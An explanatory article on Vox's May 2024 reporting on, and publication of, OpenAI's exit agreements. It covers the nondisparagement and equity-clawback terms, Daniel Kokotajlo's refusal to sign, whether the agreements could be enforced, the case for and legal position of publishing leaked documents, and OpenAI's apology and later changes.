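# Vox's publication of OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024

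## What departing OpenAI employees were asked to sign

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published by Vox on 17 May, Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Five days later she published key parts of the paperwork, signed by senior executives including the chief executive, Sam Altman.

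### Equity at OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI was then a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit and valued at about $80 billion. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. Vox reported that employees often got most of their expected pay as equity, and they tended to assume that equity was theirs once it had vested.

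Vesting means earning a promised stake by staying in the job. The default schedule appears in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the founding papers of the entity that held employees' equity. Nothing vested during the first year, a quarter vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. An employee with a $4 million grant who left after exactly two years would therefore have $2 million of vested equity and lose the other half. Departing employees normally lose their unvested equity, but OpenAI put the vested half at risk too.

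The equity came as profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on future profits rather than shares of stock. (OpenAI converted them into standard equity when it restructured on 28 October 2025, according to the National Law Review.) Holders could not sell or otherwise transfer them without OpenAI's consent. Beth Barnes, a former employee who went on to run research at METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) that OpenAI did not let her donate her equity, put it in a charitable fund or give it to a colleague.

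Until OpenAI went public or paid out profits, a tender offer was in practice the only way to turn profit participation units (PPUs) into cash. In a tender offer, a private company lets current and former employees sell equity to chosen buyers. OpenAI decided when to hold one, what price to set, how many units people could sell and who could take part.

### The holding-company agreement

Departing employees' troubles began with the agreement that established Aestas, the holding company. Vox calls this agreement the incorporation documents. Altman signed it on 10 April 2023. His signature appears three times on one page, once for the entity that managed Aestas and twice as attorney-in-fact for the holding company's members. How much he knew about the agreement's contents was later disputed.

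Section 7.5(c) gave a departing member 60 days to sign "a general release of claims". Anyone who missed the deadline would have their units, including vested ones, "cancelled and reduced to zero". A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, and most of the section fits that meaning. The release was to cover matters up to the day of departure, and OpenAI could not use it to diminish a member's rights over later acts or omissions. The section does not mention criticism. However, the release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI write the document and present it when the member left.

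Piper wrote on Twitter that nobody she spoke to at OpenAI had given the line much thought, and that even a careful reader might have expected to sign an ordinary waiver of claims. A commenter copied her posts into *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The agreement also let OpenAI remove a member and, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce that person's vested units to zero. Vox described this power as covering any employee the company terminated, but the published text is narrower. Losing one's job was a ground for removal from the holding company but was not among the grounds for reducing units to zero, which included "Cause" and a good-faith finding that a person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests. This limit might not have reassured an outspoken former employee, since OpenAI could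 have tried to argue that public criticism was materially adverse.

OpenAI could also buy out a former employee's units at any time for their "Fair Market Value" in cash. This would be harmful only if the price were unfair, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) that OpenAI's official fair market value for the units was $0. Section 7.9 of the agreement, on tender offers, let the manager choose, without giving a reason, who could sell.

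### The separation letter and the exit agreement

Employees who resigned received a letter about the end of their employment. In the version used that year, OpenAI (2024) told anyone with vested units to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". This sentence appeared among notices about expense reports, key cards and health insurance. The letter also declared the employee a "Withdrawn Member" of the holding company as of their last day of work, which started the 60-day period. Diane Yoon signed the letter as vice president of people, and Jason Kwon signed as general counsel.

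The next document was the exit agreement, which OpenAI's staff called the General Release and Separation Agreement in their emails but which is headed "General Release". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed for the company. According to Mowshowitz, he signed one copy as late as 29 April 2024. In several of the agreement's 25 paragraphs, the employee gave up every claim against OpenAI that the law allows a person to give up, including claims over unpaid bonuses, discrimination, retaliation and whistleblowing. In exchange, the employee would "retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". OpenAI offered no severance pay or anything else.

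Other paragraphs went well past a release of claims:

- **Nondisparagement.** The employee promised to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. It also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, affiliates and equity holders.
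- **Noninterference.** The employee promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with current or prospective employees, founders, suppliers, vendors or investors.
- **Nondisclosure.** The employee promised to keep the terms of the exit agreement itself confidential "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or domestic partner, parents and children, but would be liable if any of them told someone else.

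The nondisclosure clause made the other two hard to detect, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or was barred by contract from voicing them. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it. The text is slightly narrower, since it covers the "terms" and the settlement amount, but a former employee who explained that they couldn't criticise OpenAI would still have disclosed a term.

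For any breach, OpenAI could claim damages with no upper limit, seek a court order, take back the equity and recover its legal fees if it won. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco. The employee could still file charges with a government agency, give it information and take part in its investigations, but could not collect any money from OpenAI as a result. The employee could also speak about sexual harassment and exercise labour rights that the law does not let people sign away.

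The confidentiality agreement that researchers signed on joining OpenAI already left them little freedom to describe its internal affairs after they left. In her comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Barnes pointed out that the nondisparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. For example, it could have stopped a former employee from criticising a published safety policy.

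### Seven days

The holding-company agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the exit agreement became void after seven days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, former employees had a week to read a long legal document, find a lawyer and decide whether to sign, with potentially millions of dollars at stake.

OpenAI pushed back when departing employees asked for more time to sign. When one asked for another week, OpenAI replied by email that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

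According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI always extended the deadline when someone challenged it. He also spoke to a person who drafts such contracts for a living and who initially defended OpenAI. That person thought anyone who takes equity should expect a nondisparagement clause, and anyone who signs without a lawyer has only themselves to blame. But the same person thought a seven-day limit was seriously wrong, and that a "release of claims" could not fairly become a lifelong ban on criticism.

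Most people signed. When one departing employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer, OpenAI dropped its warning that he could lose his units. In later documents, it wrote that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events", which meant he would keep his units but be unable to sell them.

The two threats differ little for the employee with $2 million of vested units. This example values the units at the latest tender offer price and ignores tax.

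| What happens | Value on paper | Cash available |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, and OpenAI admits them to a tender offer | $2 million | Up to $2 million |
| Refuses, and OpenAI cancels the units | $0 | $0 |
| Refuses, and OpenAI bars them from tender offers | $2 million | $0 while the bar lasts |
| Signs, criticises OpenAI, and loses the resulting case | $0 if OpenAI recovers the units | $0, plus damages and legal fees |

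Exclusion is somewhat better for the employee than cancellation, because the company might one day go public, pay out profits or relent. If the employee saw a one-in-four chance of that happening soon enough to matter, the units would be worth roughly $500,000 to them, a loss of three quarters of their value. Vox pointed out that, while excluding people this way, OpenAI could still truthfully say it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity. When asked whether OpenAI used or planned to use this tactic, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". That answer leaves open what would happen to someone who refused to sign.

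### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He says he urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety" and saw little change afterwards. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team in an email that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems neared human-level intelligence. He then declined to sign the exit agreement.

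In a June 2024 New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo said his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. It made up most of what he owned, and he was ready to lose all of it. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the value at about $2 million. Estimates can be expected to differ for an asset with no open market, and Kokotajlo himself found the units hard to value. Replying to a post by simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, he guessed that they came to at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to a reader that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up.

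He explained in the same discussion, "Basically I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future." He did not yet know what he would want to say, and he was unsure whether the sacrifice was worth it. He was also not completely free to speak, because the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still applied.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity, though he expected to lose nearly everything he had when he declined to sign. Piper's first article said he "had to surrender" the money, and Kokotajlo himself wrote at the time of equity he "gave up". OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. Later that month, Mowshowitz wrote that Kokotajlo would keep his units, though it was still unclear whether OpenAI would let him sell them. The encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* also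 says he confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept them. Both accounts that he kept the units are secondhand, but they agree with each other and with OpenAI's statement.

Mowshowitz also wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, which is probably an overstatement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists three other former employees, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, as free of the agreement, either because they did not sign it or because OpenAI never offered it to them. Kokotajlo stood out because he refused with most of his wealth at stake and then let people know.

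### Whether the exit agreement bound anyone

There is a decent case that much of the exit agreement was unenforceable, which a lawyer writing as Vilfredo's Ghost set out in *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees* (2024). A contract requires consideration, meaning that each side must give something of value in return for what it gets. An employer can usually impose new terms on current staff because it offers continued employment in exchange, but it can't offer that to someone who is leaving. Letting departing employees keep their vested PPUs is no new benefit, because they already own them. The two sides had also never reached a "meeting of the minds" on criticism, since employees had agreed in advance only to a general release, a term that does not normally include a lifelong ban on disparagement.

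The lawyer, who was not licensed in California and had not seen the contracts, said the argument could fail if OpenAI had offered something extra for signing or if its earlier paperwork had defined "general release" in an unusual way. The documents that Vox published mostly support the employees on these points. The exit agreement offers nothing beyond the vested units, and the holding-company agreement describes an ordinary release of past claims. OpenAI's best reply would have been that the units had come with a condition from the start, so employees never owned them outright, and that employees had agreed to a release in a form "acceptable to the Company". A court or arbitrator would have had to decide what terms that phrase allowed OpenAI to add.

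One commenter on *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, who was not a lawyer, suggested a workaround in which a departing employee would have their own lawyer draft a plain release of claims, then sign and deliver it within the 60 days. But under the same phrase, OpenAI could have declared that release unacceptable.

Labour law offered narrower protection. In 372 NLRB No. 58, the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise, ruled against separation agreements that ban disparagement and forbid discussion of their own terms. But the ruling is based on employees' right to act together over their working conditions. Mowshowitz reports that Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer who offered his services to former OpenAI staff, likewise said that an employer may not forbid talk about working conditions but can lawfully ban some other criticism. Section 12964.5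 of California's Government Code protects disclosure of conduct that an employee has reason to believe is unlawful, such as harassment. It probably would not protect the criticism that safety researchers were most likely to make, that OpenAI was building dangerous technology too fast, unless the speaker believed that this amounted to a crime.

Barnes had signed the exit agreement. She later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially under a strict reading of the nondisparagement clause. When she signed, she assumed the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and it never occurred to her that OpenAI might claw back her equity. She wrote that signing probably still had some effect on her, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

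People also disagreed about what the noninterference clause covered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* interpreted it as a ban on any action that might damage the company's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under the agreement and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, objected in the comments that it was meant only to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. The post's reply was that "interference" in contracts typically means anything that disrupts or impairs a business. Hilton's reading is closer to the wording, which covers relationships with listed groups and doesn't mention the company's value. But the list includes investors and prospective employees, so a former researcher who warned a recruit away from OpenAI over its safety record would have had some reason to worry.

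Hilton thought that enforcing one of these agreements would have looked extremely bad for OpenAI, so their main effect depended on how constrained each person felt. That seems right, and it is why doubts about enforceability were only a partial defence. A departing employee with a week to decide could not know how an arbitrator would rule, and the loser would pay both sides' legal fees. Even winning might not have undone everything, because the exit agreement said that if one clause was struck down, the other terms, including the surrender of legal claims, would still apply.

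### Before and after 2019

Not everyone who signed risked losing equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has asked departing employees for permanent nondisparagement promises since at least 2017, and that more than 500 people may have agreed to them. In 2017 OpenAI was purely a nonprofit and its staff had no equity. The threat to vested units came later. In a May 2024 message leaked to Vox, Kwon told employees that the provision had been in place since 2019.

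The earlier agreements could still keep people quiet after OpenAI lifted the ban on criticism in 2024. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee from 2017 described an email from human resources that released them only from the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation clauses. The duty of secrecy remained, so the former employee asked for permission to reveal that the ban had existed and said nothing in public until OpenAI agreed.

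## How Vox checked and published the documents, and the case for doing so

Kelsey Piper had heard years earlier that OpenAI made departing employees promise not to criticise it. The rumour alone was not much of a story, because companies fairly often give severance pay in exchange for such promises. When she looked into it in 2024, she was shocked to learn that OpenAI was getting employees to sign by threatening their vested equity. She gave this account in *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, a podcast interview with Patrick McKenzie, who writes about technology and finance and once worked in communications at the payments company Stripe.

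Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a grant-funded section of Vox meant to choose subjects more for their importance than for their likely audience. She had covered OpenAI since 2018. Many journalists she knew dismissed its talk of transforming the world as hype, but she took it seriously and so watched the company more closely. Sceptical readers could see that as bias, and her first article does mix reporting with opinion.

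### From rumour to documents

On Monday 13 May 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. News broke the next day that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were leaving. They had co-led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever was also a co-founder and the chief scientist.

Sutskever's farewell message was warm and conventional, while Leike's first one read, "I resigned." According to Piper, outsiders spent the next few days guessing whether OpenAI had forced the two men out, whether they were protesting against a secret project, or whether this was delayed fallout from the board's brief firing of Altman in November 2023. Former OpenAI employees, who were best placed to know, weren't talking about it.

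On the morning of Friday 17 May, Leike explained his departure, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Piper, who had seen the exit agreement, reported its main terms in an article published the same day. Leike's public criticism is consistent with her report, because he had left only the day before and was still within the 60 days for signing a release, so he may not have signed anything yet.

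The first article described the contract without reproducing it, so readers had to trust Piper. Soumith Chintala, an AI researcher, asked on Twitter that afternoon whether the report was "confirmed and real". About four hours later he wrote that several former OpenAI employees had told him it was. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces both posts in *OpenAI: Exodus*. On Saturday Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it. After that, the main factual dispute was over who had known about the provision.

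Piper addressed that dispute in a second article on Wednesday 22 May, which had key documents embedded at the bottom of the page. Vox added three versions of the offboarding documents on the afternoon of 23 May.

### How Piper checked the claims

Former employees gave Vox hundreds of pages of documents. In a note on her methods, Piper describes working backwards through them. She began with an exit agreement that offered the employee nothing for signing except equity they already had. She then read the second agreement OpenAI sent to a man who had challenged the first, and saw that the company had switched to a different threat instead of defending the original one. OpenAI had cited the holding-company agreement for its authority, so she read that too and scrolled down to see who had set it up. All three signatures were Altman's. She messaged her boss that Sunday night to ask if they could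 speak briefly by phone.

Piper also reviewed emails between employees and OpenAI's human resources staff. The most useful came from people who said they would rather use email when the company suggested a phone call. They then listed the clauses they objected to and offered to sign a version without them. Piper told McKenzie that this gave them a clear record of the company "being shifty in various ways".

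The different types of documents support one another. The seven-day limit appears in both the emails and the exit agreement, and the demand for a release appears in both the separation letter and the holding-company agreement. A forger or a confused source would have had trouble making the documents agree in this way, and checking that they agreed did not require taking OpenAI's word for anything.

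It was harder to establish whether the practice was unusual. Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law and looked for comparable companies. In posts quoted by Mowshowitz, she wrote that the other leading AI labs had no similar policy and that TikTok was the only other major company she had found with similar behaviour. Her search is weaker evidence than the contracts themselves because, as Mowshowitz points out, companies design such arrangements to keep the public from finding out about them, so a search will miss some.

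Before publishing, Piper asked OpenAI about the allegation. She told McKenzie that some reporters "hide the ball" by asking for a chat about unspecified reporting. Her email instead stated that OpenAI was telling employees it would cancel their vested equity unless they signed a secret nondisparagement agreement, and it asked to see the agreement. She did not expect to get a copy, but it would have helped her check her facts. Her colleague Sigal Samuel, who was reporting on the resignations, also contacted OpenAI. According to the newsletter version of Piper's article, the company did not respond. A spokesperson sent a statement only after publication. When Piper then asked whether OpenAI would sue former employees who showed her their agreements, the reply was "you have our statement. Thanks."

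Piper thinks a reply could have helped OpenAI, since the company might have corrected the policy "before it even hit the news". McKenzie described how such exchanges used to go. A local newspaper would ask a bank about its wrongful foreclosure on a grandmother, and the bank would ask for a week or two, cancel the foreclosure and accept an embarrassing story that ended with the problem fixed. Piper agreed that reporters can't always wait that long, especially if rivals have the same story or a source may go public alone. She is guessing about what OpenAI would have done, but by Altman's account his staff were already rewriting the exit papers, so the company could easily have promised a fix. It is also hard to argue that Vox ambushed OpenAI, because the company didn't answer the email.

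### The public-interest argument

Piper's articles contain the parts of an argument for publication, which can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. OpenAI asked the public to trust it with a technology that it described as dangerous.
2. Former employees were among the few people able to judge whether it deserved that trust.
3. The exit agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI and from disclosing that they had agreed not to.
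4. The public was therefore likely to mistake their silence for approval.

Publishing the terms would let people stop making that mistake.

Plenty of evidence shows that OpenAI asked for trust. It had stopped releasing its models openly, citing safety. Altman told Bloomberg in 2023 that "no one person should be trusted here", and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Piper in 2019 that OpenAI wanted broad input on how to govern the technology. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, remembered working with OpenAI researchers in 2019 and 2020 on a report about how AI developers could prove they were behaving responsibly. The report recommended that employees be able to raise concerns safely. Kwon later dated the equity provision to 2019, so OpenAI was already threatening departing employees' equity while its researchers worked on that recommendation.

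Former employees' original confidentiality agreements still covered most internal facts, so the exit agreement mainly kept the public from hearing their opinions of things everyone could see. Piper's example was a former employee who tells a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper is poor. This makes the public's loss smaller but still real, because it is worth knowing that someone who ran a safety team thinks a company's priorities are wrong, even if they can't give all their reasons. Leike's thread was major news even though it had little technical detail.

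People read the silence of departing staff in opposite ways, so "silence looked like approval" is a bit too simple. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz argued that if the people leaving believed humanity was in danger, they would break their agreements, so their cryptic resignations were probably "a nothingburger". Another, James Miller, thought outsiders would take the lack of compliments in Leike's two-word message as a coded warning of extinction. Neither could know how much of the silence was due to the contract. Mowshowitz concluded that the scarcity of accusations from former staff was no longer strong evidence that they had nothing to accuse OpenAI of, which seems to me a better premise.

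The argument would hold even if no vested equity had been at stake. Piper told McKenzie that she disapproves even of companies that offer severance in exchange for silence, because society benefits when former employees can criticise their employers. She also thought the story would not have "caught fire" without the vested equity. Many people who had no view on AI safety could see that a company should not take back pay that employees had already earned.

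### What the papers added to the description

The four premises justify telling the public that the ban existed and roughly how it worked, which the article of 17 May had already done. Reproducing the documents needs a further reason, and the best one is that it let other people check what OpenAI's executives and Vox itself had told them.

In *OpenAI Fallout*, Mowshowitz quickly converted the images to searchable text and compared them with OpenAI's account of events. The company said it had noticed the problem in February and begun updating its papers in April, yet Lightcap had signed an exit agreement with the old language on 29 April. Mowshowitz could not have made that comparison if Vox had only described the documents as "recent". Business Insider cited the holding-company agreement of 10 April 2023, which bore Altman's signature, as a challenge to his statement that he "did not know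 this was happening". The signature doesn't prove what Altman understood, because chief executives sign long documents they have not read.

Readers could also catch Vox's overstatements about OpenAI's power to cancel units and about the nondisclosure clause. The meaning of the noninterference clause remained open to argument. Jacob Hilton disputed *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*'s interpretation of it, but both sides could read the text they were arguing about.

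### Objections

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. According to Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Rob Bensinger thought that a company trying to build artificial general intelligence should guard its intellectual property with extraordinary care, and he counted unusual strictness about this in OpenAI's favour. He objected to a rule that permanently barred former employees from criticising OpenAI but let them praise it. A rule meant to protect secrets would treat both the same way, since praise can reveal a training method as easily as criticism can.

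An exit agreement contains nothing as dangerous as the training recipe for an unreleased model. If the same sources had given Vox such a recipe, the security objection would have been very strong, because a competitor or a hostile government could use it and no later correction would undo that. The holding-company agreement is somewhat more sensitive than an exit agreement because it sets out how OpenAI handled equity, which might help a rival recruit. That is an ordinary commercial disadvantage, and OpenAI had already sent the exit terms to departing staff who might join a rival.

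Leaks can also make people inside a company less frank with one another. McKenzie accepts that employers may reasonably fire people for leaking, but he would advise an employee who is protecting their ability to enforce rights under a contract very differently from one who leaks "the contents of the all-hands on Friday" (a company-wide meeting). He thinks nobody benefits from the second kind of leak.

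Most of what Vox used was on the acceptable side of McKenzie's line. An exit agreement is a demand addressed to its recipient, and publishing it exposes nobody's half-formed thoughts. But McKenzie was talking about keeping a record, which is a smaller step than giving it to a reporter. In this case, keeping records and sharing them with a reporter were connected because each former employee was negotiating alone and under a duty of secrecy. Piper believes the paper trail was "ultimately really helpful" in getting OpenAI to apologise and reverse the policy.

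One leaked item, Kwon's message to employees about the equity provision, was closer to the all-hands meeting. In it, he took the blame for the provision going unnoticed. Executives who expect to read their internal messages in the press will probably write blander ones. Vox had a fair reason to quote this one, since it concerned the same contracts and bore directly on what the leadership knew. But the reasons for publishing a contract do not automatically justify publishing an internal message about it, and publishing a leaked argument over research plans would need a much stronger reason.

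One objection to publication is that some of Vox's sources may have signed the nondisclosure clause they were helping to expose, and so broken a promise. That matters whether a source leaks contract terms or technical secrets. Kokotajlo showed that a person could refuse to sign, though at great cost, and Beth Barnes, who did sign, wanted a reputation for keeping agreements. But this promise was weaker than most, because OpenAI obtained it under threat and offered nothing new in return. Signers also promised to hide the promise itself, so keeping it would have helped OpenAI do the same to the next person. I think that is a good reason to break this particular clause, though it would be a poor reason to break an agreement to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

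The last objection is that Vox chose what to publish. It reproduced a small part of what it had, and its documents came from people with a grievance. A reader can't tell from two cases of seven-day deadlines how many others faced the same pressure. Vox added three versions of the offboarding documents, which helped by showing that the language appeared in more than one person's paperwork. OpenAI also had its own copies of everything and could have published any missing context. Instead it described the agreement as "standard" and apologised. Technical leaks are harder to check in this way. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, and outsiders who had not seen the material could only guess whether it was harmful.

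### The publisher's legal position

Vox had not signed an exit agreement, so OpenAI could not have sued it for breaking one. OpenAI would have needed a claim that can be brought against outsiders, most likely tortious interference with contract, which means wrongfully causing someone to break an agreement with somebody else.

The First Amendment, which guarantees free speech and a free press, gives American publishers considerable protection. The Supreme Court applied it to leaked material in Bartnicki v. Vopper. *Public concern outweighs privacy* (Bischof, 2001) describes how an unknown person illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, one of whom talked about going to people's homes "to blow off their front porches". A local taxpayers' leader found the recording in a mailbox and gave it to radio hosts, and stations broadcast it. The court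 ruled six to three that the broadcasters were not liable under wiretapping laws, because they had taken no part in the recording and the conversation was a matter of public concern.

The ruling has limits. Justices Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, whose votes the majority needed, stressed that the public interest was "unusually high" and the privacy interest "unusually low", in part because of the threat of violence. The majority also left open whether the First Amendment protects the publication of trade secrets. *News Gathering Practices After Bartnicki v. Vopper* (Rogers and Grubbs, 2002) advised media lawyers to weigh how newsworthy the information was, how intrusively someone obtained it and what part the reporter played.

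Peavy v. WFAA-TV, a Texas case, shows why the reporter's part matters. A man was illegally recording his neighbour's phone calls, and a television reporter told him not to edit the tapes or switch the recorder on and off, so that nobody could question their authenticity. A federal appeals court held that a jury could find the reporter liable for procuring the illegal recordings. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case after deciding Bartnicki.

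Vox was in a better position than the Pennsylvania broadcasters in one respect, because nobody had tapped a phone and OpenAI itself had sent the exit papers to the former employees. Rogers and Grubbs add that courts tend to treat documents as less private than intercepted calls. But there was no threat of violence to make the public interest "unusually high" in Breyer's sense. Piper also sought out sources rather than passively receiving the documents, and she knew they were under a nondisclosure clause because the clause was the subject of her story. Rogers and Grubbs thought a reporter might arguably face liability for encouraging a source to obtain trade-secret documents in violation of the law or company practices.

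Lower courts have mostly sided with reporters who ask questions of people under such agreements:

- **California.** The company that controlled the late singer Jenni Rivera's assets sued over a television series that drew on her former manager's confidential knowledge. An appeal court held that the First Amendment protected the broadcaster, Univision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *First Amendment Limits Media Liability for Inducing Breach of Nondisclosure Agreement*. The ruling later became a citable precedent. Piper could have relied on it only in part, because Univision had not known about the nondisclosure agreement when it bought the rights, and the judges declined to settle the broader question.
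- **New York.** Donald Trump demanded $100 million from the New York Times and its reporters for persuading his niece Mary Trump to hand over tax records covered by a settlement agreement. A trial judge dismissed the claim, holding in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy that reporters may engage in "legal and ordinary newsgathering activities without fear of tort liability". Public Citizen notes that the judge would also have rejected the claim under New York's common law. These facts are closer to Piper's, though a New York trial ruling does not bind courts elsewhere.

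Vox therefore had a strong defence, though defending a lawsuit still costs money. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *MSG revives legal theory that once haunted 60 Minutes* describes how CBS held back an interview with the tobacco whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand for months in the 1990s because its lawyers feared this kind of claim. Madison Square Garden has since used the same theory against Wired, and its lawsuit could force Wired to turn over communications with its sources. Many states have shield laws that would block such a demand from a private company.

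None of these rulings released a source from a contract. Rivera's company sued both Univision and the manager, whom it accused of breach of contract, but the First Amendment ruling concerned only Univision. Similarly, a court could have protected Vox while an arbitrator enforced the exit agreement's penalties against a former OpenAI employee.

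## What OpenAI said and what it changed

Within a week of Vox's first article, OpenAI apologised for one provision in its exit agreements and then released most former employees from the ban on criticism. Altman posted the first apology on 18 May 2024, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign an exit agreement or a nondisparagement clause. He said the old exit papers did contain a provision about cancelling equity, but added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

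In the message that leaked to Vox, Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. On 22 May he, Altman and Lightcap took questions about the contracts at a regular staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

Later that day OpenAI gave Vox a fuller statement, saying it would drop nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It also promised to contact former employees itself. Piper called this a huge step forward from Altman's post, which critics thought had done too little for people who had already signed.

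OpenAI sent the messages on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the company's assurance that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed. OpenAI also wrote that recipients "may have been informed" that they had to sign to keep their units, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). This wording understated OpenAI's role, since its own staff had told them this in letters that carried Kwon's signature.

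### "Never clawed back"

OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity is probably true. The published documents show no such cancellation, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, seems to have kept his equity. In June 2024 OpenAI told CNBC that it had also never forced anyone to sell units back for $0.

But it is also what one would expect if the threat had worked. A company only has to decide whether to carry out a threat when somebody defies it, and most people signed. A departing employee who gave up the right to criticise OpenAI to protect $2 million of vested units lost no equity, which is consistent with Altman's statement. The threat may have been a bluff, but the employee had no way to know that at the time.

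Altman also wrote in his post, "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop." That is accurate only as a promise about the future, because the holding-company agreement had required departing employees to sign a release to keep their vested units.

### What the executives knew

Altman signed the holding-company agreement on 10 April 2023, thirteen months before he wrote that he had not known about the provision. His signature does not prove that he read the agreement, which was an amended version of an earlier one. If the provision dated from 2019, the lawyers may have carried it over without anyone pointing it out to him.

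Critics reply that such a term is too unusual to go unnoticed, because a lawyer would normally mention it to the person signing. Some also ask what Altman thought departing employees were getting in return for promising never to criticise the company, since OpenAI paid them nothing extra. This second argument works only if he knew they were making that promise, and his post doesn't make clear whether he did.

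An innocent explanation is harder to find for Kwon and Lightcap, because the papers they signed made clear that departing employees had to sign to keep their vested units. Staff may have added both signatures to a template that neither man reread, but someone senior presumably approved the template.

Kwon's "month" also conflicts with OpenAI's statement that it noticed the provision in February. If he was writing between 18 and 22 May, his team caught it in the second half of April, and the exit agreement of 29 April may have contained the old terms only because OpenAI hadn't fixed them yet. But if OpenAI noticed in February, it kept using the threat for at least two months after it knew.

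Someone switched to the tender-offer threat for the employee who hired a lawyer, and had evidently thought about the original wording. Vox could not establish who authorised the switch.

Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the holding-company agreement without Altman's knowledge. In reply, Kwon apologized for the distress caused and promised to do better, but did not explain. Together, the documents make it hard to believe that no senior executive knew about the threat, though they don't show whether Altman did.

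By early June, one employee who had just resigned had written in a company Slack channel that, after hearing the leadership's responses, "my trust in them has been completely broken", according to CNBC. The employee tagged Altman and asked how he expected to be trusted with artificial general intelligence if the company couldn't manage the more basic task of not threatening people who left.

### Todor Markov's declaration

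In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a court filing of lying about the exit agreements. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission, and twelve former employees asked the judge for permission to submit a brief. Markov attached a three-page declaration. Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that he called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements and how involved he was in them.

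Markov described an all-hands meeting about the agreements. According to Futurism, Altman told staff there that he did not know about the clause, and Vox published the papers with his signature immediately afterwards. This was probably the meeting of 22 May, the day of Vox's second article.

Markov can describe what Altman told employees, so his declaration is good evidence that Altman repeated his denial to them. It adds little on whether the denial was false, because Markov seems to have inferred what Altman knew from the same signature that everyone else had seen. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes Markov as saying that "this course of events" led him to his conclusion.

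Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he said about Altman.

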